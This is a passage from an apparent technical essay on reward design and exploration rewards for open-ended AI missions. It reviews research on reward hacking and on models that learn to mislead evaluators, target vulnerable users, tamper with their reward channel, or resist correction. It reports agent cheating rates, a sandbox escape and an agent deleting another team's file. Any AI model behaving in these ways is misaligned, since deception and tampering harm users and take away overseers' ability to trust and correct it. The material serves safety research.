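$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are a policy's expected returns under the two functions.

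In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never gives a worse set of rooms a higher score than a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic a higher score than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much.

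Even the proxy that covers two rooms fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy doesn't help.

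This is a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A dishwashing robot's reward fails it if some policy leaves the dishes dirty but solves climate change, even though no robot would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may also never cause trouble in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more useful test for a designer who already has a tolerable policy. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy, and counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the result is worse than the original policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy, and proves that, under certain conditions, the best policy for the corrected reward does not count as reward hacking in this sense.

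A designer might hope to avoid the problem by making the reward model very accurate. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* why low error on the training data isn't enough. Let $D(x)$ be the share of the data that shows behaviour $x$. The average error is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_x D(x)\,|\hat r(x) - r(x)|$$

so the error for any one behaviour can be as large as $\varepsilon / D(x)$. Suppose one clip in a thousand shows an agent crawling under loose rock. The true reward for this is −1, but the model predicts 9. If the model is right about everything else, its average error is only 0.01. An agent whose best real option is worth 8 will now crawl under loose rock every time. Testing the model on more clips from the same source will give the same reassuring average.

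Fluri and colleagues prove that a small enough error guarantees good behaviour if the data covers everything the agent could do. But the rarer a behaviour is in the data, the smaller the error has to be. For any fixed level of error, some sets of data still allow a very bad policy to look best, and the usual penalties for moving away from the starting policy don't remove the problem in general.

One remedy is to be pessimistic about unfamiliar behaviour. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the plain best fit can fail while one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data covers enough. Another remedy is to train several reward models and be cautious where their scores differ, which reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it. Both suit a chatbot better than an explorer, because a pessimistic model gives a passage a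 low score simply for being unfamiliar, and an explorer should be looking for unfamiliar passages.

Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation, for example by satisficing. They also recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, where people can check it before deployment. This advice is sensible if they can tell a good policy from a bad one.

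### Fooling the evaluator

In the experiments with gold models, the comparisons were correct by definition. But a person can misjudge what she sees, and a reward model that fits her comparisons perfectly then learns her mistakes.

An early example came from OpenAI's 2017 work on learning from comparisons. Researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and evaluators watched it through a camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The researchers fixed this particular illusion by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, but they could do so only because they had noticed it.

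In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in written work. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each result. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple checks people were likely to run.

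Nobody had trained the models to mislead, so this is better evidence than experiments that induce deception on purpose. The time limit probably made the evaluators easier to fool, but evaluators of most real systems are also short of time. Someone judging a report on an unmapped cave also has far less to check it against than someone who has a passage of text.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse evaluators who see only part of what happens in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let $G(h)$ be the true return of history $h$. The evaluator sees only observations $o(h)$, from which she forms a belief $B$ about what happened. If she rates the return she expects given her belief, training favours the policy with the highest

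$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{h' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(h))}[G(h')]\Big]$$

In other words, the agent maximises how well she believes things went. This differs from the true value $J(\pi)$ by her average errors:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

where $E^+$ is how much she overestimates the agent and $E^-$ is how much she underestimates it. Now compare the policy that looks best with the one that is truly best. If the policy that looks best has a lower true value, it must make up the difference by raising $E^+$ or by lowering $E^-$.

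Suppose a good cave expedition is worth 8 and one that damages the cave is worth 2. If a report doesn't mention damage, the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that the expedition went well, so she rates the expedition $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 2 = 7.4$. If the report mentions damage, she rates it 2. An agent that damages the cave therefore gains 5.4 points by leaving the damage out of its report. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

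An honest agent also has a reason to waste effort. A good expedition worth 8 is rated only 7.4. If the agent spends part of the day photographing undamaged walls, the expedition is worth only 7.6, but the evaluator sees the photographs and rates it 7.6. The agent will take the photographs, although she would have preferred more exploring. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that when such training fails to produce an optimal policy, it produces one or both of these behaviours.

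If the designer knows what the evaluator saw and how she forms beliefs, the learning program can sometimes correct for her limited view and recover the true return. In other cases, the missing information leaves several possible values for the return. Giving the evaluator a better view is more dependable where possible.

### Helping the evaluator

Assisted evaluation gives the evaluator AI helpers. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which people use reward modelling to train agents on smaller tasks that are easier to judge, then use those agents to help judge a larger one. One helper might check a cave map against the agent's distance measurements, while another compares the agent's photographs from before and after the visit. The evaluator would still decide whether the expedition was good, but with better information.

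In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Human judges picked the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% in a simple baseline without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Persuasiveness did harm in Wen and colleagues' study, which took its reading questions from the same collection. A likely reason is that each debater had an opponent with an incentive to expose its mistakes.

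OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to criticise programs. This critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with the critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic did alone.

All of these tasks had errors that somebody could verify. Helpers can make it much harder to fake a map, because they can check whether distances and photographs match. They help less in judging whether a career change was good for someone, or whether an unusual line of exploration is promising. In *TASTE*, language models picked the better of two research proposals little more often than chance. The designer also has to train the helpers on somebody's judgement. Gao and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a way to reduce the gap between evaluators' answers and what people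 really want, but add that it has theoretical limitations.

### Changing the evaluator

An evaluator who has all the facts can still give scores that depend on how the agent has influenced her. An agent that works with her for months can improve its ratings by giving her what she likes or by changing her preferences to favour what it produces.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Some of the models learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it hadn't, and others encouraged users' harmful habits, including drug use. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A designer who tested such a model on a few dozen typical users would probably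 see nothing wrong. OpenAI saw a milder version of the problem with real users in 2025 and withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered them excessively.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training and having another language model filter out manipulative conversations. These measures sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers wrote weaknesses into the simulated users' descriptions, so the study can't show how many real people would reward manipulation. It is strong evidence that a model trained on ratings will learn to find vulnerable users if there are any, but because the conversations were short, it is weaker evidence that such a model will change what people want over months or years.

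Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine these longer-term changes in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Suppose an agent plans a person's free time for ten weeks. At first, she would rate each week of reading 5 and each week of short videos 1. But if she spends two weeks watching videos, she develops a taste for them, and would then rate a week of videos 9 and a week of reading only 3.

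| Plan | Her ratings at the time | By her original tastes | By her later tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks of reading | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Ten weeks of videos | 74 | 10 | 90 |

An agent that maximises her ratings will choose the videos, while one that goes by her original tastes will leave her with her books. Which agent serves her better seems to depend on the activity. Suppose we replace the videos with the violin, and she finds the first two weeks of practice dreadful but loves it afterwards. The numbers are exactly the same, but the agent that goes by her original tastes now seems to be the one failing her.

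Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what an agent should optimise when people's preferences can change. They find that each one either gives the agent a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be useful. A short-sighted agent, for example, would never choose the videos, because the first week scores 1 instead of 5. It would never suggest the violin either, and it would still use any manipulation that raised the score within the week.

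### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while optimising it. They propose two conditions to stop the agent from steering which reward function it learns.

Suppose an agent has to find out whether today's expedition should serve the geologist or the conservationist. It can earn 9 points by the geologist's standards or 3 by the conservationist's. A rota names the person in charge, and the agent thinks both names are equally likely, so reading the rota and doing what that person wants will earn 6 points on average. But if the learning process accepts the word of whomever the agent asks, the agent will ask the geologist and earn 9.

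Such an agent may even choose something that is worse by everyone's standards. Suppose it can make sure that the geologist is in charge, but doing so takes time and lowers its score by a point on both standards, to 8 on the geologist's and 2 on the conservationist's. The agent will still do it, because a certain 8 is better than the average of 6 it would otherwise expect.

Let $\rho(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after history $h$. The process is unriggable if the agent can't change these probabilities on average, whatever policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ we compare:

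$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\rho(R \mid h)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\rho(R \mid h)] \quad \text{for every } R$$

This prevents the agent from choosing whom to ask, but it doesn't quite rule out all interference. The agent could swap the two names on the rota before reading it. Each person would still have a 50% chance of being in charge, but if the agent knows that the best cave for geology is open only on the conservationist's days, the swap would put the geologist in charge on the days when there is most to find.

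A process is uninfluenceable if the agent learns about the reward function only by learning facts about the environment:

$$\rho(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $\mu$ is a possible environment. In the example, the original rota determines who is in charge, and swapping the names only makes it harder for the agent to find out. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

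These conditions suit the rota exactly, because a fact exists before the agent arrives. They are harder to apply to well-being, because whether somebody will love the violin may not be settled until she has played it, and the agent helps decide whether she plays. The designer can make the process uninfluenceable by using the tastes she had at the start, or those she would have developed without the agent. But the result is again the over-cautious agent that never suggests a violin.

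### Taking over the feedback channel

Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They note that a reward function could in principle penalise all tampering if the state recorded the effects of tampering. If the reward is a person's approval, she can disapprove of tampering only after she finds out about it.

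Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that a sufficiently capable agent would probably interfere with how its reward is delivered. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The agent could hypothesise that the reward is the number on the box or that it is the number that reaches the camera. Its past data cannot distinguish these hypotheses if nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

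A capable agent would see that it could test which hypothesis was right with little effort, and that the answer might help it get much more reward. The test would favour the camera hypothesis, because the reward really does arrive through the camera. The agent could then get the maximum reward for ever by controlling what reaches the camera, whatever happens to the world. It would also have a reason to stop people from restoring the original arrangement, and to keep acquiring resources, since these would make its reward a little more secure.

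The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at coming up with hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of an experiment.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers had in mind.
- The experiment is cheap whichever hypothesis is true.
- The agent has enough possible actions to be able to intervene.
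- It can outmanoeuvre people who try to prevent this.

Today's agents clearly don't generally meet all of these assumptions, and a designer can try to make any of them false. Replacing the box with a human evaluator changes little, because her judgement still has to reach the agent through some physical process.

The most disputed premise is that the agent plans to maximise reward. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes an agent during training, and that what the agent comes to pursue is a separate question. If exploring has always earned the reward, training may have produced an agent that wants to explore. Such an agent might understand that it could control the camera but not want to. The objection is convincing about what is possible, but it has less force against an agent that explicitly searches for plans with the highest predicted reward,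 which is the kind of agent the textbook definition of an optimal policy describes.

Whether trained language models seek reward is a question for experiments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known case that supports Turner. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

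Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, then tested whether models pursue what their grader rewards. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader favours a certain style of code and another authority, such as the user, favours the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used the style measures how strongly the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's. In checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, this difference tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the differences for other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. Late in training, the model's honesty in two tests also depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

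These checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so they don't show how released models behave. The result may also not be general, since the blogger vigji found in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) that the effect didn't appear in Olmo 3, an open model. In a different kind of test, Anthropic described 52 supposed errors of reward models to a model and trained it to exploit 47 of them, to see whether it would also exploit the rest. The trained model readily admitted that it wanted a high score. These results suggest that training can, but need not, produce an agent that aims at the reward process.

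*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) looks for designs that give even a reward-maximising agent no reason to tamper. One principle is that the agent should judge possible futures by its current reward function. An agent that currently gets points for mapping caves would then see little value in a future where it gets points for doing nothing, because no caves would get mapped. Another is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, so that the agent gains nothing from an observation it knows is misleading. If the agent learns its reward function from people, the learning process should also be uninfluenceable.

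An agent that judges the future by its present reward function may try to prevent a correction it foresees, because by its present standards the corrected agent will do worse. This is a problem for open-ended missions, whose designers expect to change their minds. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that plans as if its reward function will never change, which removes the reason to resist. All of these principles concern the agent's incentives, and a designer who trains a large neural network can't assume that it will plan as they prescribe.

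### How often agents cheat

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

The security startup Gray Swan measures how common cheating is on more ordinary tasks. As of early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 20 models, with rates that included these:

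| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal describes a case in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A single rate therefore combines reward tampering with much less ambitious failures. It also does not measure motive, since an agent can cheat out of a narrow habit without aiming at reward in general.

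The differences between the top and the bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but differences between neighbours may be. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automatic monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and warns that its counts are lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

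Cheating rates also depend heavily on circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen any earlier work.

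All these tests measure cheating on tasks where someone can say how the job should have been done. An agent that leaves damage out of its cave reports, or gradually teaches a user to enjoy its advice, might score no worse on these tests than an honest agent.

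## Exploration as a mission

Exploration is unusual among open-ended missions because a program can calculate a reward for it from the agent's own learning, so there is no evaluator for the agent to mislead. Researchers call such a reward intrinsic motivation. It might be a bonus for entering a new place or for seeing something the agent failed to predict. The best-known weakness is that some of these rewards keep an agent in front of a screen of random noise forever. Even the rewards that avoid this problem don't distinguish a major discovery, such as a great chamber, from a trivial one, such as an unusual arrangement of pebbles.

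### Means or mission

Exploration is usually a means to something else. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the standard formula for this case:

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the reward from the task, $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ is the weight on the intrinsic reward. An agent searching a cave for a lost caver needs to explore only until it finds her. If exploration is the mission, $e_t$ is always zero and the agent learns from $i_t$ alone. A flaw in $i_t$ then does more damage, because no task reward draws the agent away from whatever it is stuck on.

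*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) shows how useful exploration can be as a means to another goal. In one experiment, agents had to explore a nine-room maze whose only reward was 1 point for reaching the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the room, while those also rewarded for curiosity typically learned to reach it every time.

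### Counting visits

The simplest intrinsic reward is a bonus that shrinks as the agent returns to the same place:

$$i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}}$$

$N(s_t)$ is the number of visits to state $s_t$ so far. The first visit earns a reward of 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Because the reward depends on past visits, the agent has to remember the count, as with the list of rooms.

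Plain counts are useless in a cave or a video game, where the agent almost never sees exactly the same picture twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replace them with pseudo-counts. A model estimates how probable a picture is, given everything the agent has seen. If this probability is $\rho$ before the agent sees the picture and $\rho'$ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

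$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

For instance, if the probability rises from 20% to 27.3%, the pseudo-count is about 2. A familiar kind of picture barely changes the model, so it has a high pseudo-count even if the agent has never seen that exact picture.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps in which most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, their agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

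A screen of random noise traps a counting agent that counts pictures, because every picture on the screen is new and the agent's bonus never falls. An agent that counts places moves on, because its bonus for standing in front of the screen falls to a tenth after 100 looks. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) adds that a novelty bonus can work despite a screen that flips between a few preset images and still fail with one that shows an endless series of new ones.

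### Rewarding surprise

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for what it fails to predict. The agent trains a model $f$ to predict what it will see next, and its reward is the size of the error:

$$i_t = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Suppose a screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so each look at the screen earns the squared error, 0.25. A new passage might earn 0.16 on the first visit and less on later visits, as the model learns what is there. The agent will therefore prefer the screen from the start and never have a reason to leave.

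Burda and colleagues tested this kind of curiosity in 54 environments with no other reward, and it worked surprisingly well. Two versions of the agent outscored random play in 70% and 75% of the Atari games. Another curious agent discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. When one agent controlled both players in Pong, its rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the game's software.

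These results reflect the design of games as much as the value of curiosity. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers put new sights where they want players to go, so an agent that looks for new sights will also score points. A cave has no designer to guide an explorer this way, and even in a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

They then put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The result exposed a weakness in a method that *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) had proposed to avoid such distractions. The method predicts only changes that the agent could cause or that could affect it, so it can ignore leaves blowing in the wind.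 But an agent with a remote control causes the noise itself, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains.

A later method, random network distillation (RND), does not require predicting the future. The agent trains one network to copy the output of another, fixed network with random settings, and its reward is the copying error. The error is low for familiar sights and high for new ones, so it roughly substitutes for counting. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), RND and two count-based methods did about equally well on the standard version of *Montezuma's Revenge*. When actions had more random results, the paper's own count-based method did better than RND.

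### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber also proposed the first remedy for the noise problem, which is to reward the improvement in the agent's predictions:

$$i_t = e_n - e_{n+1}$$

Here $e_n$ is the prediction error before the agent learns from a new observation, and $e_{n+1}$ is the error afterwards. The agent should earn no reward for watching a screen of noise, because it doesn't get better at predicting the noise. It earns a reward for exploring a new passage until it has learned what is in it.

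The improvement is hard to measure. Suppose the agent predicts 0.5, sees white, and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards white, to 0.55. Its error on the picture it has just seen falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, which looks like progress. The same happens after each new picture, although the agent gets no better at predicting the screen.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) avoids rewarding an agent for watching noise by comparing errors on observations that the model hasn't yet trained on. A second network learns to predict what the previous model's error would have been, and the reward is that prediction minus the current model's error. These two values are equal on average for a screen of noise, so the reward averages zero. In tests with added noise, the agent explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with other intrinsic rewards.

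Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, use a second network to estimate how much error will remain once the model has learned all it can. The agent's reward is its current error minus this estimate. They compared the method with older ones on a grid of 900 squares. Half the squares each had a fixed picture of 200 black or white dots, and the other half showed a new random picture at every visit. The agent started on the random side, next to the boundary. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well its model predicted the fixed pictures:

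| Reward | Average error on the fixed pictures |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, given the picture | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND, given the position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |

Predicting grey for every dot would give an error of about 7.07, so the agent that sought prediction errors had learned nothing useful. RND worked much better when it measured the novelty of places rather than pictures. The agent that counted visits did badly even though it counted places. One drawback of counting is that it rewards visits to unlearnable squares as much as visits to learnable ones. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result for one-step learning progress to noisy measurements.

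Random movement did well partly because the grid had no walls, so an agent could easily wander into the learnable half. The researchers designed this small test around the noise problem and haven't yet tried the method in larger environments. The results are good evidence about why the older rewards fail, but they do little to show that the new one would work in a real cave.

Learning progress is also limited as a reward, because a pattern that the agent's model is too simple to learn yields no more reward than noise. Bhaskara and Wang regard this as an efficient use of a limited model, but it would also lead an agent to ignore the calls of a bat colony because it couldn't make sense of them.

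### Agents that seek knowledge

The most principled of these rewards is information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about the world. The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and gives each hypothesis $\nu$ a probability $w_\nu$. Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, and its reward is the fall in entropy when an observation changes them from $w$ to $w'$:

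$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w_\nu \log_2 w_\nu, \qquad i_t = \mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w')$$

Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a screen is always white and that it turns black or white at random. The agent's uncertainty is 1 bit. If it sees black, it knows that the screen is random, so it gains 1 bit of information. Every further look earns zero because the agent has nothing left to learn from the screen.

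Earlier knowledge-seeking agents used a simpler reward, which was larger the less probable the agent considered what it saw:

$$i_t = -\log_2 \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_t)$$

Here $\nu(e_t)$ is the probability of observation $e_t$ under hypothesis $\nu$. In a world without chance, something can be improbable only because the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true, so this reward also leads it to seek knowledge. But the agent keeps earning 1 bit each time it looks at a random screen, even when it is certain that the screen is random. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau, who proposed such an agent in 2011, admitted in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that it might stare at a detuned television for ever.

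Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, prove that an agent that maximises information gain doesn't treat noise as information. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates this on a small grid with one noisy square. Two agents with the older kind of reward stayed with the noise, while the one that sought information gain explored normally. Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids traps it can't escape from, where it would have little left to learn.

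Information gain is better suited to an agent whose mission is to explore than to one that explores in order to perform a task. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, in their setting, information gain is at most $1/\hat N$, so after 100 visits it is at most 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the bonus based on counts. They cite an earlier proof that a bonus that shrinks this fast can't guarantee nearly optimal performance on a task, because the agent may stop exploring before it has found the best action. When exploring is the mission, there is no separate task to perform. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter write in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) that knowledge-seeking reduces the trade-off between exploring and using what one knows to "simply exploration".

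An agent that considers every hypothesis about a real cave would need far more computing power than exists, and Aslanides and colleagues present these agents as models of rational behaviour rather than as practical algorithms. Hou and colleagues propose a measure of learning progress as a substitute for information gain that takes less computation. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this measure is zero exactly when information gain is zero.

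### Data for any later reward

Another approach gives exploration a definite goal. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work into two phases. The agent first explores without any reward. Somebody then supplies a reward function, and the agent has to work out a good policy from its records, without going back. It has explored enough if, for every possible reward function $r$,

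$$V^*(r) - V^{\pi_r}(r) \le \epsilon$$

$V^*(r)$ is the value of the best policy for $r$, $V^{\pi_r}(r)$ is the value of the policy the agent works out, and $\epsilon$ is a margin the designer chooses. The geologist and the conservationist could both use the same records without having to say beforehand what they care about.

For each place in turn, the algorithm gives the agent a temporary reward for being there at a particular time, and an ordinary learning algorithm finds policies for getting there. The agent then follows policies picked at random from this collection and records where each action leads. When someone supplies a reward function, a planning program uses these records to find a good policy for it.

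Some places are so hard to reach that even the best policy gets there only once in a million attempts. The algorithm can neglect them because rewards have a fixed maximum, so such rare visits would add almost nothing to the average reward. This is reasonable for most tasks, but it could be a serious omission for an explorer, since the designer may most want to see a place that no policy can reliably reach.

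Preparing for every reward is expensive. With $S$ places, $A$ actions, and expeditions of $H$ steps, the number of expeditions needed grows as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

$$\text{one known reward: } \frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{any reward: at least } \frac{S^2AH^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

In a cave with 100 places, preparing for any possible reward therefore takes roughly 100 times as many expeditions as learning from one known in advance. If there are too many places to list, the agent has to generalise from some to others, which does not always work. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) cites a proof that, under one common assumption about how values generalise, the number of expeditions needed grows exponentially with their length. The paper gives a practical algorithm that relies instead on an assumption about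 how the environment behaves.

The guarantee covers every reward that depends on what the agent recorded. If the agent's sensors don't detect bats, the conservationist can't use its records to protect them. The guarantee also assumes that each expedition starts afresh in an unchanged cave. A real agent that visited every ledge to prepare for any reward might drive the bats away before the conservationist could ask for their protection.

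### Which discoveries are worth having?

An agent rewarded for information gain could keep earning reward for years by memorising the position of every pebble in a cave. Each position is new and learnable, and learning it reduces the agent's uncertainty. Most people would rather the agent looked for another chamber. None of the rewards discussed so far captures this preference, because they measure how much the agent learns regardless of whether anyone wants to know it.

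On the website *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2008), people supplied the missing judgement. A visitor saw a small set of images, each drawn by a simple neural network, and picked the ones they liked. The site made slightly altered copies of those networks to produce the next set, and the visitor picked again. Visitors could publish their images for others to breed further. Starting from simple shapes, people arrived at recognisable butterflies, skulls and cars.

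*Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), by the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, describes how Stanley bred an image of a car from an image of an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels. Nobody breeding the images had to say what they were looking for. If Stanley had set out to breed a car, he would have had no reason to pick the alien.

### Can an objective get in the way?

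Lehman and Stanley draw a general argument from such cases. The steps that lead to an ambitious goal often don't resemble the goal, so a search that keeps only what looks closer to the goal will throw them away. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and keeps whatever differs most from earlier results. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the novelty of a result $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar results so far:

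$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

In one experiment, researchers evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. Selecting robots that finished nearer the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, because most runs got stuck in the dead ends. Selecting robots that finished somewhere new solved it in 39 of 40.

This is convincing evidence against a bad objective. Straight-line distance to the exit is misleading in a maze, and a designer who knew the layout could have rewarded progress along the correct route instead. On an open-ended mission the designer doesn't know the route, so the argument is strongest there. But novelty search also depended on the designer, who had to decide that two robots differed if they finished in different places and not, for example, if they moved differently on the way. It also depended on the maze's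 outer wall. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the wall, robots could keep finishing in new places by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search did little better than searching with the distance objective.

The Picbreeder evidence has a similar limit. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Woolley and Stanley took images that people had bred and had a program try to evolve them again by selecting for similarity to the finished image. The program usually failed with the more complex images. This shows that people can reach striking images without planning to, and that selecting for similarity is a poor way to reach them again. But because the targets were all images that people had already found, it doesn't show that someone who needs a picture of a car should breed unrelated images in the hope of finding one.

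Picbreeder's visitors gave graded feedback without an objective. They judged each set of images by what they liked in it, and could change their minds when something better turned up. An evaluator scoring a cave expedition can do the same by judging whether it found something interesting, rather than how much of a fixed list it covered.

### A language model's idea of interesting

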